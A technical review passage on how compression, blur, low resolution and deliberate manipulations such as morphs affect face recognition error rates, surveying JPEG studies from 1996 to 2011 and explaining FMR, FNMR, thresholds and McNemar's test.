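# How Image Alterations Affect Face Recognition: Compression, Filtering and the Early Studies of Manipulated Faces

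## How face recognition decides, and the kinds of altered image

Face recognition is the automated comparison of face images to establish whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to search collections of mugshots. In each case a computer compares a new photograph, the probe image, with a stored reference photograph, the enrolled image. An alteration is any change to either photograph during or after capture. A passport office may compress the enrolled image to fit it on a chip, a cheap camera may blur the probe, and an applicant may smooth away wrinkles or blend in another person's features before handing the picture over. An alteration that somebody makes to change the face is a manipulation.

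An altered image can cause a face recognition system to reject the right person or accept the wrong one. A traveller wrongly rejected at a gate loses a few minutes seeing an officer, but an impostor who gets through may never be noticed. Both errors are now rare with good photographs. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) cites tests by NIST, the US standards agency, in which the best system failed to find the enrolled person in only 0.13% of searches through a gallery of 12.4 million.

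### From photograph to decision

Kim and colleagues divide the process into enrolment and recognition. At enrolment, the system takes a photograph, checks its quality and reduces it to a template, a compact list of numbers that describes the face. At recognition, it makes a template from the probe, computes a similarity score for the two templates and bases its decision on that score. Passport chips, where enrolled images are typically stored, hold the photograph itself. *Performance of Face Recognition Algorithms on Compressed Images*, a NIST report by Quinn and Grother (2011), gives two reasons for this. Each maker has its own template format, which other makers' systems cannot use, and an authority that discarded the photograph could not benefit from better software later. The drawback is that any change to the photograph before it reaches the chip carries into every later comparison.

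The software first has to find the face in the picture, a step called detection. In *Facial Metrics for EES (EESFM)*, a survey for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) trace detectors from the Viola-Jones method of 2001 to deep networks. Viola-Jones looks for simple patterns of light and dark and needs a roughly frontal face. On the hardest part of WIDER FACE, a common benchmark, average precision rose from 13.7% for Viola-Jones to 93.8% for a 2021 network. Average precision combines how many of the faces a detector finds with how many of its finds are real.

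If an alteration stops the detector from finding the face, the system has no template to compare. Quinn and Grother call this a failure to enrol when it happens to the enrolled image and a failure to acquire when it happens to the probe, and they warn that heavy compression can cause it. Their remedy is to locate the eyes before compressing. Test results are harder to interpret when the detector puts the face in the wrong place, because the system then makes a useless template and the error appears as a low score instead of a failure to enrol.

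The software next aligns the face. It locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then shifts, rotates and scales the picture until they sit at standard positions, and crops the rest. A photograph that has been tilted or enlarged therefore comes out much as it would have without the change. However, rotation and uniform scaling cannot undo a stretch in one direction, and an alteration that displaces the landmarks misaligns the whole face.

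Image alterations do most of their harm at template extraction. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) used three open-source networks of a typical design, ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace. Each turns an aligned face image of 112 × 112 pixels into a template of 512 numbers, which researchers call an embedding because it places the face at a point in a 512-dimensional space. The numbers combine everything visible in the face, including scars, age and expression, so nobody can tell from them which part of the face an alteration has affected.

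The system then compares the two templates, a and b, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score s is 1 when the templates point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. If s reaches the threshold, the system declares a match. An alteration does no further damage at this step, but the threshold is based on scores from some set of photographs, and a value that works well for clean photographs may work poorly for altered ones.

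### Three families of algorithm

How much an alteration changes the template depends on how the algorithm computes the template. The studies of altered faces have used three broad kinds of algorithm.

Subspace methods treat a photograph as a list of pixel brightnesses and describe it by its coordinates along a few learned patterns. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns along which a training set of faces varies most. Turk and Pentland's eigenfaces are patterns of this kind, and each face is described as an average face plus a weighted sum of eigenfaces. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the basis of the Fisherfaces method, finds patterns that separate different people while ignoring differences between photographs of the same person. Independent component analysis (ICA) is designed to find components that are statistically independent, a stricter condition than being uncorrelated,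 as PCA's are. In PCA every pixel affects every coordinate, so a change in lighting, or an eye a few pixels out of place, can shift the entire template. Fine noise does less harm because the leading patterns are coarse.

Local-feature methods describe small patches of the face separately. Local binary patterns (LBP) encode which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than it is, then count the codes in each region. The scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) finds distinctive points and describes how the brightness changes around each. Damage to one patch does not change the descriptions of the others, but a loss of fine texture across the whole image affects all of them.

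Deep networks learn their own features from large collections of photographs. FaceNet, an early example, trained on triplets of photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. Training adjusted the embeddings until the matching pair was closer together than the non-matching pair by a set margin. Newer networks such as ArcFace apply the margin to the angles between embeddings.

According to the survey *Deep Face Recognition* (2018), subspace methods led the field in the 1990s, hand-designed local features in the early 2000s, and deep learning after 2012. In another survey, *Face Recognition* (2019), appearance-based methods, which include PCA, stopped leading as early as about 1997, and more than 80% of the listed methods from 2018 use deep learning. Research on altered images lagged behind these advances. Quinn and Grother complained in 2011 that earlier compression studies tended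 to use outdated algorithms and fairly small sets of photographs, at a time when the best algorithms were often cutting their error rates tenfold every few years. An error rate from a PCA study is therefore a poor guide to how a present-day border gate will perform, even where the damage to the image is the same.

### Counting the errors

To measure accuracy, a tester runs many mated comparisons (two images of the same person) and many non-mated ones (images of two different people), and counts the errors at a threshold T. The false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) are

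FMR(T) = non-mated comparisons scoring T or more ÷ all non-mated comparisons

FNMR(T) = mated comparisons scoring below T ÷ all mated comparisons

Raising T lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. To get a single figure, testers often quote the equal error rate, the value the two rates share at the threshold where they are equal. Another summary, d-prime, needs no threshold. It is the distance between the average mated and non-mated scores in units of their typical spread:

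d′ = |μₘ − μₙ| / √((σₘ² + σₙ²) / 2)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the mated (m) and non-mated (n) scores. Bhatta and colleagues found values between 7.85 and 10.27 for one-to-one comparisons of mugshots, depending on the network and the demographic group. The measure assumes that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, and a good system makes its errors far out in the tails, where that assumption is least safe. For this reason they also measured the gap between the lowest thousandth of mated scores and the highest thousandth of non-mated ones.

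In an invented example, mated scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold is 0.45. The threshold is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the FNMR is about 0.6%, or one rejection in 160 mated comparisons. If an alteration lowers the mated mean to 0.60, the threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations below it, and the FNMR rises to about 6.7%, or one in 15. The FMR does not change if the non-mated scores stay the same.

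Suppose also that the non-mated scores have mean 0.10 and the same spread, which gives an FMR of 0.023%. Then d-prime falls only from 6 to 5, and the equal error rate rises from 0.13% to 0.62%. A tester could correctly report the same alteration as a modest loss of separation, a more than fourfold rise in error, or an elevenfold rise.

### Keeping or resetting the threshold

Alterations can move the non-mated scores too, and then much depends on what the tester does with the threshold. One option is to leave it where it was. Another is to reset it after the alteration so as to restore the original FMR. Continuing the example:

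| Effect of the alteration | FMR at 0.45 | FNMR at 0.45 | Threshold that restores an FMR of 0.023% | FNMR there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023% | 0.6% | 0.45 | 0.6% |
| Mated mean falls to 0.60 | 0.023% | 6.7% | 0.45 | 6.7% |
| The same, and non-mated mean falls to 0.05 | 0.003% | 6.7% | 0.40 | 2.3% |
| The same, and non-mated mean rises to 0.20 | 0.62% | 6.7% | 0.55 | 31% |

In the bottom row, the alteration makes false matches 27 times as common at a gate that keeps its threshold. A tester who resets the threshold would report an FNMR of 31%, which would not show that the gate had become easier for impostors to pass. Resetting the threshold measures how much identifying information the altered image retains, while keeping it measures how the gate performs when its operator does not know about the alteration, as is usual when someone is trying to deceive the gate.

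Quinn and Grother ran six commercial algorithms on enrolled images that they had shrunk or compressed. They first reset the threshold each time to give a false match rate of 0.1%, then held it at the value that gave 0.1% on uncompressed images. With the threshold held, the false non-match rate tended to rise as the images got worse, but the false match rate never rose. They thought this was the right way for a system to fail, since one that accepted poor images too readily would encourage people to submit them. The finding covers shrinking and compression, which were not designed to fool the algorithms.

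### Searching a list

All this concerns verification, the one-to-one comparison of a person with a claimed identity. Identification is a search: the system compares the probe with everyone on a list of N people. If the search amounts to N separate comparisons, each is another opportunity for a false match. The false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people not on the list that nevertheless produce a hit, is then, according to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*,

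FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

or about N × FMR while that product is small. The FMR of 0.023% in the example would give a false hit in about 21% of searches through a list of only 1,000. NIST adds that the formula does not fit a significant minority of search algorithms, some of which adjust their scores so that the length of the list makes no difference.

Many searches have no effective threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) uses a threshold of zero to represent investigation, where a human examiner is expected to look through the candidates. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that such a search always ranks somebody first, even when the person in the probe image is not in the gallery.

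In verification, an alteration that lowers only the mated scores can cause only false rejections. In a search without a threshold, it can also make the system rank the wrong person first, because the right person's score has to beat the highest score among all the wrong people. Bhatta and colleagues found that blurring or shrinking the probe lowered the mated scores and left the non-mated scores nearly unchanged. When they reduced the probe to 28 × 28 pixels, ArcFace ranked the wrong person first in more than 10% of searches for women.

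A threshold guards against this, but when images are poor it can also reject nearly everyone who is on the list. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, searched lists of up to about 13,000 people, using mugshots of Black men only and ten separately trained copies of AdaFace. They first set a threshold of 0.495, the equal-error point for good probes. With that threshold unchanged, they reduced the probes to 14 × 14 pixels, with about 5 pixels between the eyes, and the system accepted only 0.6–1.7% of the people who were on the list. They then reset the threshold to the equal-error point for each combination of list and image quality, which gave values from 0.296 to 0.519. With the degraded probes, the system now accepted 63–72% of people who were on the list, but also 28–38% of people who were not.

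That retuned threshold is an idealisation, because finding it requires knowing in advance who is enrolled. Testers can also reset a threshold in two ways, and the results are not comparable. Resetting for equal error lets false positives rise along with misses, whereas resetting to a constant FMR, as Quinn and Grother did, means that only misses rise.

### Which of the two images is altered

Quinn and Grother altered only the enrolled image, and Bhatta and colleagues only the probe, so each comparison still included one good photograph. Shi and Jain (2019), in *Probabilistic Face Embeddings*, also tested pairs in which both photographs were degraded. They took one good photograph per person from a standard dataset and added increasing amounts of blur, noise or occlusion. As the degradation increased, the similarity between a degraded photograph and its own original fell towards 0, while the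 similarity between degraded photographs of different people rose towards 1, the score for identical images.

They then looked for the same pattern in photographs that had not been deliberately degraded. In IJB-A, a collection of unconstrained pictures and video frames, the lowest-scoring mated pairs mostly combined a good image with a poor one, while the highest-scoring non-mated pairs consisted entirely of poor images. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021) offers an explanation: as a person's face becomes unrecognisable, its embedding leaves the region for that person and joins a separate cluster of unrecognisable faces. Unrecognisable photographs of two strangers therefore end up close together and far from any good photograph.

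The finding that degradation never raises the FMR holds when a poor image is compared with a good one. It would be unsafe to assume the same for a system that compares poor probes with poor enrolment photographs. Shi and Jain's most extreme scores come from very severely damaged images, which a quality check at enrolment should catch, if the system has one.

Whether the altered image is the probe or the enrolled one also matters in practice. A bad probe spoils one attempt, and the traveller can usually look into the camera again, but a bad enrolled image stays in use for as long as the document is valid. Where applicants supply their own photographs, the enrolled image is the better target for someone who wants to deceive the system, because they can take their time preparing it and use it many times.

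### Sorting the alterations

Alterations differ in cause, form and intended effect. An alteration is accidental if it is a by-product of something else, such as saving storage space or standing too far from the camera, and deliberate if someone set out to change how the face looks. A geometric alteration moves parts of the face relative to one another, while an alteration of appearance leaves them in place and changes brightness, colour or texture. The intended effect may be to avoid recognition, to pass as someone else, or to achieve something unrelated to recognition.

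| Alteration | Usual cause | Form | Effect sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, blur, low resolution | Accidental | Appearance | None |
| Stretching, lens distortion | Accidental | Geometry | None |
| Printing and scanning | Accidental | Mostly appearance | None |
| Surgery and cosmetics | Deliberate | Either or both | Usually none; sometimes avoiding recognition |
| Retouching and beauty filters | Deliberate | Either or both | Usually none |
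| Morph (a blend of two or more people) | Deliberate | Both | Letting one person pass as another |
| Face swap | Deliberate | Both | Passing as someone else |
| Optimised pixel changes | Deliberate | Appearance | Avoiding recognition or passing as someone else |

Surgery and cosmetics do not fully fit this scheme because they change the face before the photograph is taken. They still create the same difficulty for the algorithm, and researchers can imitate them by editing photographs.

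It is often impossible to establish the cause of an alteration from the image alone. For fully frontal photographs, the international standard ISO/IEC 19794-5:2011 permits only compression, rotation in the plane of the picture, cropping and scaling after capture, which rules out retouching and morphing. Merkle and colleagues surveyed which of the standard's requirements software could assess. They left out the rule on processing after capture because they said compliance cannot be checked.

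Which error rate matters depends on the purpose of the alteration. Someone who wants to avoid recognition needs a false non-match. This helps a person on a watch list, but at a passport gate it only brings an officer over. Someone who wants to pass as another person needs a false match with that particular person, and the ordinary false match rate (FMR) is a weak guide to whether they will get one. Testers usually compute the FMR from pairs of people who made no attempt to resemble each other, so it can stay the same at every level of compression and blur even when the system accepts an image made for impersonation. Tests of impersonation therefore need to count how many of the manipulated images match the person they were meant to impersonate.

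## JPEG compression in the first studies, 1996 to 2009

Almost every photograph reaches a face recognition system in compressed form. Passports still store the face as a JPEG or JPEG2000 file, and Andreas (2026), in *Assessing Lossy Image Compression for Face Recognition*, looks for settings that would fit a usable face image into 1,024 bytes, small enough for a printed barcode. Both formats are lossy, so the decompressed picture differs from the original. The first experiments mostly found no loss of accuracy until the files became very small, and several found a slight gain. Around 2000, many engineers assumed that compression must reduce accuracy and avoided it where they could.

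### What JPEG and JPEG2000 throw away

An uncompressed colour photograph uses 24 bits per pixel (bpp), eight each for red, green and blue. A JPEG encoder converts these into one brightness value and two colour values. The eye notices changes in colour less than changes in brightness, so the encoder usually keeps the brightness of every pixel but only one pair of colour values for each square of four pixels, which leaves six numbers instead of twelve. Most of the early face studies used greyscale photographs, which start at 8 bpp, so the encoder skips these steps.

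The encoder next cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each:

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

Here f(x,y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y of the block, u and v run from 0 to 7, C(0) is 1/√2, and every other C is 1. The coefficient F(0,0) is eight times the block's average brightness. The other coefficients measure how strongly the block resembles wave patterns that are coarse for small u and v and fine for large ones. At this point the 64 coefficients still hold all the information in the 64 pixels.

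The loss occurs during quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, which the decoder multiplies by the same step size. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 83 for a coarse pattern becomes 5 and is decoded as 80. With a step of 60, a coefficient of 21 for a fine pattern becomes 0 and remains 0 after decoding. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, and the JPEG quality setting scales them all together. A final, lossless stage compresses the rounded numbers, storing long runs of zeros in very little space.

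JPEG2000 uses a wavelet transform instead, usually on the whole picture at once. The transform splits the image into a half-size version and the detail needed to restore the full size, then splits the half-size version the same way, and so on. The encoder rounds the coefficients and can drop the least important bits until the file reaches a chosen size. Quinn and Grother explain that reaching a target size with JPEG means compressing the image repeatedly at lower and lower quality settings.

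JPEG and JPEG2000 both discard fine detail first, but they produce different artifacts. Quinn and Grother describe blocky edges and "mosquito" noise around sharp contrasts in JPEG, and blur and ringing in JPEG2000. JPEG's blocks appear because, at 0.2 bpp, it has on average about 13 bits for each 64-pixel block, enough to store little beyond the block's average brightness.

Delac, Grgic and Grgic, in *Image Compression Effects in Face Recognition Systems*, a 2007 chapter from the University of Zagreb, measured the damage to a sample face by its peak signal-to-noise ratio:

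PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMS)

At 1 bit per pixel (bpp) the two formats were close. JPEG scored 34.0 decibels and JPEG2000 scored 36.0, equivalent to root-mean-square (RMS) errors of about 5 and 4 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. At 0.2 bpp, JPEG scored 19.9 decibels and JPEG2000 scored 26.0, or RMS errors of about 26 and 13 levels.

### The vendor test of 2000 and the 10:1 rule

Much of the early work used FERET, a collection of portraits from a US government research programme. Its standard gallery holds one photograph each of 1,196 people. The probe sets contain 1,195 photographs with a different expression, 194 with different lighting, and 722 taken on later dates, up to 1,031 days after the gallery picture. A subset of 234 later-date probes was taken at least 18 months after the gallery picture.

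Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2001), in *Evaluation Report*, describe the Facial Recognition Vendor Test 2000, a US government evaluation of commercial systems. They left the gallery uncompressed and compressed the 722 later-date probes with JPEG at ratios of 10:1, 20:1, 30:1 and 40:1 (0.8 down to 0.2 bpp for greyscale pictures). Identification improved slightly at 10:1 and 20:1 and fell below the uncompressed level only at 40:1. However, they reported only a single curve, which took the best score at each rank from any of three companies' systems, so a loss in one system would not show if another did well. They asked for further studies.

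Moon and Phillips (2001), in *Computational and performance aspects of PCA-based face-recognition algorithms*, tested PCA on images compressed to 0.5 bits per pixel with JPEG and with a wavelet method only loosely related to JPEG2000. According to *Image Compression in Face Recognition*, a December 2008 survey by Delac, Grgic and Grgic, JPEG did not affect recognition and the wavelet method improved it slightly. Wat and Srinivasan repeated the vendor test's design in 2004 with PCA and LDA. Recognition improved slightly for LDA on the lighting probes, and otherwise stayed the same or declined.

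McGarry and colleagues (2004) produced the study with the most practical influence, but it is also the hardest to check. They tested JPEG2000 at 10:1 while the American standard for face images, ANSI INCITS 385, was being drafted. They found no significant loss and thought higher ratios would probably be safe too. Their 10:1 recommendation went into the American standard and then into the international one, ISO/IEC 19794-5. They used a commercial system and a vendor's database and gave details of neither, as the survey complains. Griffin and Hsu (2005), in *JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression for Face Recognition*, a presentation by the vendor Identix, say the American standard's advice on compression rested on an earlier version of Identix's own software. The 10:1 rule was cautious, since it leaves 2.4 bpp for a colour photograph, far more than any of the FERET experiments allowed.

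### The Zagreb experiments

The 2007 chapter by Delac and colleagues is the most thorough of these studies. They aligned each face by its known eye positions, cropped it to 128 × 128 pixels, masked the background and evened out the brightness before compressing it. They trained PCA, LDA and ICA on 675 photographs of 225 people. In one set-up they compressed only the probes, as if a surveillance camera were sending pictures to a police database of good photographs. In the other they compressed everything, including the training images. They measured the rank-one rate, the percentage of probes for which the top match in the gallery was the right person.

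With two formats, two set-ups, three methods, four probe sets and four levels of compression, the chapter makes 192 comparisons with uncompressed images. A selection shows the pattern:

| Probes | Method | Format | Compressed | Original | 1 bpp | 0.5 bpp | 0.3 bpp | 0.2 bpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | ICA | JPEG | Probes | 83.0 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| Expression | ICA | JPEG | Everything | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 82.2 | 75.6 |
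| Expression | ICA | JPEG2000 | Probes | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 83.4 |
| Lighting | PCA | JPEG | Everything | 47.9 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 42.3 |
| Lighting | PCA | JPEG2000 | Everything | 47.9 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 52.6 | 42.3 |
| Lighting | LDA | JPEG | Everything | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 11.3 |
| Later date | ICA | JPEG | Probes | 44.3 | 44.9 | 44.5 | 42.9 | 41.1 |
| Later date | ICA | JPEG | Everything | 44.3 | 45.3 | 44.5 | 43.6 | 36.4 |

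Recognition rates barely change down to 0.3 bpp, although Delac and colleagues call a JPEG face at that level of compression virtually unrecognisable to the eye. The rates fall at 0.2 bpp, and for ICA they fall much further when all the images are compressed. JPEG2000 has almost no effect on recognition even at 0.2 bpp if only the probes are compressed.

The 0.2 bpp results for the fully compressed set-up may be unreliable. For PCA and LDA, the JPEG and JPEG2000 rates are identical to the decimal in seven of eight cases, although the two formats produce images of very different quality. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. The ICA rates do differ between the formats.

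### When is a gain a gain?

Some of the rates in the table go up with compression. To separate real changes from luck, Delac and colleagues used McNemar's test, which suits comparisons where the same photographs go through a system twice. Photographs that the system recognises both times, or neither time, tell nothing about which condition is better, so the test ignores them. Of the remaining n, suppose that k favour compression. If compression made no difference, each of the n would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The one-sided p-value is the chance of k or more heads in n tosses:

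p = Σ (from i = k to n) n! / (i! (n − i)!) × (½)ⁿ

By convention a result counts as significant when p is below 0.05. In an invented example, compression raises the number of recognised faces from 120 to 126 out of 200. Whether that means anything depends on how many photographs changed sides:

| Newly recognised | Newly missed | Net gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 0.035 |
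| 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.055 |
| 30 | 24 | 6 | about 0.25 |

A test that compares only the totals cannot tell these cases apart. Delac, Grgic and Grgic (2005), in *Generalization Abilities of Appearance-Based Subspace Face Recognition Algorithms*, ran both kinds on one set of results, in which a version of ICA recognised 78 of 130 faces under one training condition and 89 under another. McNemar's test gave p = 0.04. The ordinary test of totals gave z = 1.42, for a one-sided p of about 0.08. (The 0.145 in their table is the height of the normal curve at that z, not the area beyond it.)

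In the compression chapter, only four gains were significant, all for PCA on the lighting probes with everything compressed, using JPEG at 0.3 bpp and JPEG2000 at 1, 0.5 and 0.3 bpp. The results at 1 and 0.5 bpp contradict the chapter's statement that compression to those rates never made a significant difference. The lighting set has only 194 photographs, so the rise from 47.9% to 51.0% means that 99 faces were recognised instead of 93. As in the invented example, a net gain of six faces is significant only if at most one face recognised before compression was lost. The largest gain, to 52.6%, is nine faces.

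Four significant gains are also few for 192 comparisons. If compression had no effect, a 5% threshold would still produce up to nine or ten apparent gains by chance. All four gains are for PCA with uneven lighting. Compression may really help in that case, or the same half-dozen photographs may equally have been counted four times. Elsewhere the gains are tiny, such as seven more faces recognized out of 722 for ICA on the later-date probes at 1 bpp. The Zagreb group's first compression study, from 2005, also found some gains, but none were significant.

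### Why subspace methods tolerated compression

The small effect of compression is easier to explain. PCA's coordinates for a face x are y = Wᵀ(x − m), where m is the average face and the columns of W are the learned patterns. If compression adds an error e to the picture, the coordinates change by Wᵀe, which is the part of the error that looks like the patterns. Delac and colleagues kept 270 patterns for images of 16,384 pixels. If the error were spread evenly over all possible patterns, only about 1.6% of its energy would reach the coordinates. At moderate compression rates the share is probably even smaller, because compression errors are concentrated in fine detail and the leading patterns are mostly coarse. LDA and ICA worked from the PCA coordinates, so detail that PCA had dropped could not affect them either.

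This protection fails once the encoder has no fine detail left to discard. At 0.2 bpp, JPEG starts to get the average brightness of whole blocks wrong, and these block-sized errors resemble the coarse patterns. If the training images are compressed too, the patterns themselves are computed from distorted images.

Researchers have often explained the gains in the same way. Blackburn and colleagues noted that compression acts as a low-pass filter, removing fine detail and keeping coarse detail. In the same evaluation, moderately shrinking the probes also improved the results slightly, and they suggested that deliberately filtering probes might help. Delac and colleagues add that removing wrinkles and facial hair should make photographs of one person taken years apart more alike.

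Smoothing is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't fit the pattern of significant gains. It should help with expression, which earlier research had linked to fine detail, and with ageing, yet neither set of probes improved significantly. All four significant gains came from the lighting probes, even though lighting changes large areas of the face at once and smoothing leaves that difference largely intact. Delac and colleagues noticed the puzzle and proposed reconstructing the compressed faces from their PCA coordinates to see what had changed. The evidence fairly strongly supports the claim that moderate compression does not harm subspace methods, but only weakly supports the claim that compression improves face recognition.

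### Does accuracy fall at 1 bpp or at 0.2?

Later accounts differ by a factor of five on how far images can be compressed before recognition accuracy falls. The 2008 survey by Delac and colleagues reports that none of the studies it reviewed found any deterioration down to about 0.2 bpp. Quinn and Grother, in their 2011 summary of earlier work, say that the Zagreb group's 2005 study used colour FERET images and found that verification accuracy typically started to drop at 24:1, or 1 bpp.

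The NIST summary does not match the group's account of the 2005 study. The study reported identification rates and concluded that compression did not significantly affect them. The survey says that verification tests with full error curves had yet to be done. The 2007 chapter, which used greyscale images throughout, also found no significant loss at 1 bpp. Part of the confusion may come from the units. A ratio of 24:1 equals 1 bpp for a 24-bit colour image but 0.33 bpp for an 8-bit greyscale image, which is close to the 0.3 bpp that the 2007 chapter gives as its safe limit.

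The survey's limit of 0.2 bpp is too low. The vendor test found a drop in recognition at that rate, and the 2007 chapter reports significant losses there for the expression and lighting probes. The chapter also reports that the differences at 0.2 bpp were insignificant for the later-date probes, but this cannot be right in every case. When all images were compressed by JPEG, the number of faces ICA recognised fell from 320 of 722 to 263. McNemar's test would give a p-value of only about 0.01 even if no face had been recognised under both conditions, which is the assumption that makes the p-value largest. For greyscale images and subspace methods, the data support a limit of 0.3 bpp.

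It does not carry over to other systems. Griffin and Hsu compressed 1,000 enrolled passport photographs, in colour and 480 × 640 pixels, and searched them with Identix's commercial software. Taking the result at the lightest compression, 6:1, as 100%, they measured:

| Compression ratio | Approximate bpp | Relative rank-one rate |
|---|---|---|
| 21:1 | 1.1 | 98.8% |
| 42:1 | 0.57 | 98.3% |
| 66:1 | 0.36 | 97.4% |
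| 91:1 | 0.26 | 91.2% |
| 115:1 | 0.21 | 81.5% |

At about 0.2 bpp this system lost nearly a fifth of its correct identifications. Its identification rate fell with each increase in compression, with no sign of an improvement from mild compression. Griffin and Hsu advised against compressing the central part of the face beyond 20:1. The background could be compressed much further, and compressing it separately cut the smallest acceptable file from 45 to 17 kilobytes.

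### Recognition without decompressing

Some researchers gave the transform coefficients straight to the recognition algorithm instead of fully decompressing the image, which avoids the inverse transform, the slowest part of decompression. The earliest example in the Zagreb survey, by Shneier and Abdel-Mottaleb in 1996, built short binary keys from JPEG's DCT coefficients. It was mainly about searching image collections and used faces as an illustration.

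Seales and colleagues (1998) combined JPEG coefficients with PCA. This works because the DCT is orthonormal, meaning that it rotates the data without stretching it, so the distance between two faces is the same in coefficients as in pixels. Chen and colleagues later proved that PCA and LDA projections are also the same in both, and found that 20 of the 64 coefficients in each block were enough to match the result with all 64 on FERET. Quantisation does change the distances, but Seales and colleagues saw a significant loss only at very low quality settings and with only a few PCA patterns.

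Eickeler and colleagues (2000) took 15 coefficients from each block and fed them to a hidden Markov model, which treats the face as a sequence of regions. In tests on photographs of only 40 people, accuracy held steady up to a compression ratio of 7.5:1 (1.07 bpp) and dropped markedly beyond 12.5:1 (0.64 bpp). They too reported a gain of 5.5% at some ratios. The marked drop in accuracy came at twice the bit rate of the Zagreb limit, which suggests that tolerance to compression depends heavily on the method and the data.

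For JPEG2000, Delac and colleagues stopped the decoder just before the inverse wavelet transform and used the wavelet coefficients for recognition. At 1 bit per pixel, ICA recognised 83.0% of the expression probes and 42.9% of those taken at a later date, compared with 83.0% and 44.3% from uncompressed pixels. In *Face Recognition in JPEG and JPEG2000 Compressed Domain* (2009), the same three researchers, Delač, Grgić and Grgić, reported that selecting the coefficients beforehand could raise accuracy significantly and save computing time.

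### Small sets, weak baselines and unlike units

Many of the reassuring results come from systems that had low accuracy even without compression. LDA recognised 22 of the 194 lighting probes using the original photographs, and still recognised 22 when all images were compressed to 0.2 bpp. This is poor evidence that compression is harmless, because a method that fails about nine times in ten has few correct recognitions to lose. The set is also so small that each photograph accounts for half a percentage point, so a real loss of two or three points could easily go undetected.

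It also helped that Delac and colleagues used hand-marked eye positions to align the faces before compressing them, which ruled out errors in detecting faces or locating eyes.

The studies are harder to compare than their shared use of FERET suggests. Wat and Srinivasan reported accuracy by JPEG quality setting, which fixes the step sizes but not the file size. At the same setting, a face in front of a bookshelf produces a larger file than the same face in front of a plain wall. The survey therefore recommends bits per pixel as the only precise measure, but this doesn't account for the number of pixels in the image. At 0.5 bits per pixel, a Zagreb crop takes up 1,024 bytes and an Identix passport photograph takes up 19,200.

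In nearly all of these experiments, the system searched a gallery certain to contain the right person and applied no threshold, so the results could not have shown whether compression makes it easier for an impostor to pass. Griffin and Hsu did test verification, and their 20:1 compression limit keeps the rise in false rejections below 1%. But they held the false acceptance rate at 0.1%, so this result does not show whether false matches would rise if the threshold stayed the same.

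## How small a face image can be: tests from 2011 to 2026

Most of the early compression studies searched a gallery with research algorithms, but designers of identity documents need to know how many bytes a photograph needs for commercial software to confirm that it shows the holder. NIST put the safe figure at about 24,000 bytes in 2011 and about 1,000 in 2025. Better recognition algorithms and newer compression formats account for part of the fall. Much of the rest comes from cropping the picture tightly and shrinking it before compressing it.

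### Six commercial algorithms in 2011

The 2011 study by Quinn and Grother tested six algorithms that Cognitec, L1 Identity, NEC, Neurotechnology, PittPatt and Sagem had submitted to a NIST evaluation the year before. It used thousands of photographs of hundreds of people against plain backgrounds. Quinn and Grother used known eye positions to rotate, scale and crop each enrolled image to the "token" layout of the ISO standard, where the eyes are always in the same place, a quarter of the picture's width apart. The distance between the eyes therefore determines the size of the picture. A distance of 96 pixels gives a picture of 384 × 512 pixels.

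Quinn and Grother first shrank the pictures without compressing them. No algorithm gained noticeably from more than 96 pixels between the eyes. The ISO standard specified only 60, but the Neurotechnology and Sagem algorithms made more errors at 64 pixels than at 96. NEC's algorithm lost very little accuracy even at 24. Quinn and Grother recommended at least 96 pixels, which suits the weaker algorithms and is sensible for a passport, because the issuing country cannot know whose software will read it.

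They then compressed the 96-pixel images with JPEG. The NEC and PittPatt algorithms lost little accuracy down to 8,000 bytes, but the Neurotechnology and Sagem algorithms began to lose accuracy at 16,000, when the pictures still looked undamaged. Quinn and Grother therefore advised against going below 24,000 bytes. For a picture of 384 × 512 pixels, that is about 1 bpp, or a ratio of roughly 24:1, close to the 20:1 that Griffin and Hsu had recommended for the central part of the face. Even at its lowest quality setting, JPEG could not compress 76% of the images with 96 pixels between the eyes to 4,000 bytes, or any of them to 3,000.

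### Shrinking before compressing

If 24,000 bytes are not available, it helps to shrink the picture before applying JPEG. A large picture leaves JPEG too few bits for each block, while a very small one has lost its detail already. Quinn and Grother found that the best inter-eye distance fell with the file size, and they fitted a formula to it:

d = min(0.464 × b^0.546, 96)

where b is the file size in bytes and d the inter-eye distance in pixels. To find the two constants, they averaged the false non-match rate (FNMR) over the six algorithms for each combination of file size and distance they had tested. They took logarithms, which gives more weight to the low error rates that matter in practice, and fitted a smooth surface to the results. A search then found the curve that ran along the lowest part of that surface.

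For an 8,000-byte file, the formula gives 0.464 × 8,000^0.546, or about 63 pixels. The cap of 96 pixels applies to files larger than about 17,400 bytes. If a photograph already has fewer pixels than the formula gives, Quinn and Grother advise keeping its original size.

Converting these sizes to bits per pixel for the token layout makes the reason for the formula clearer:

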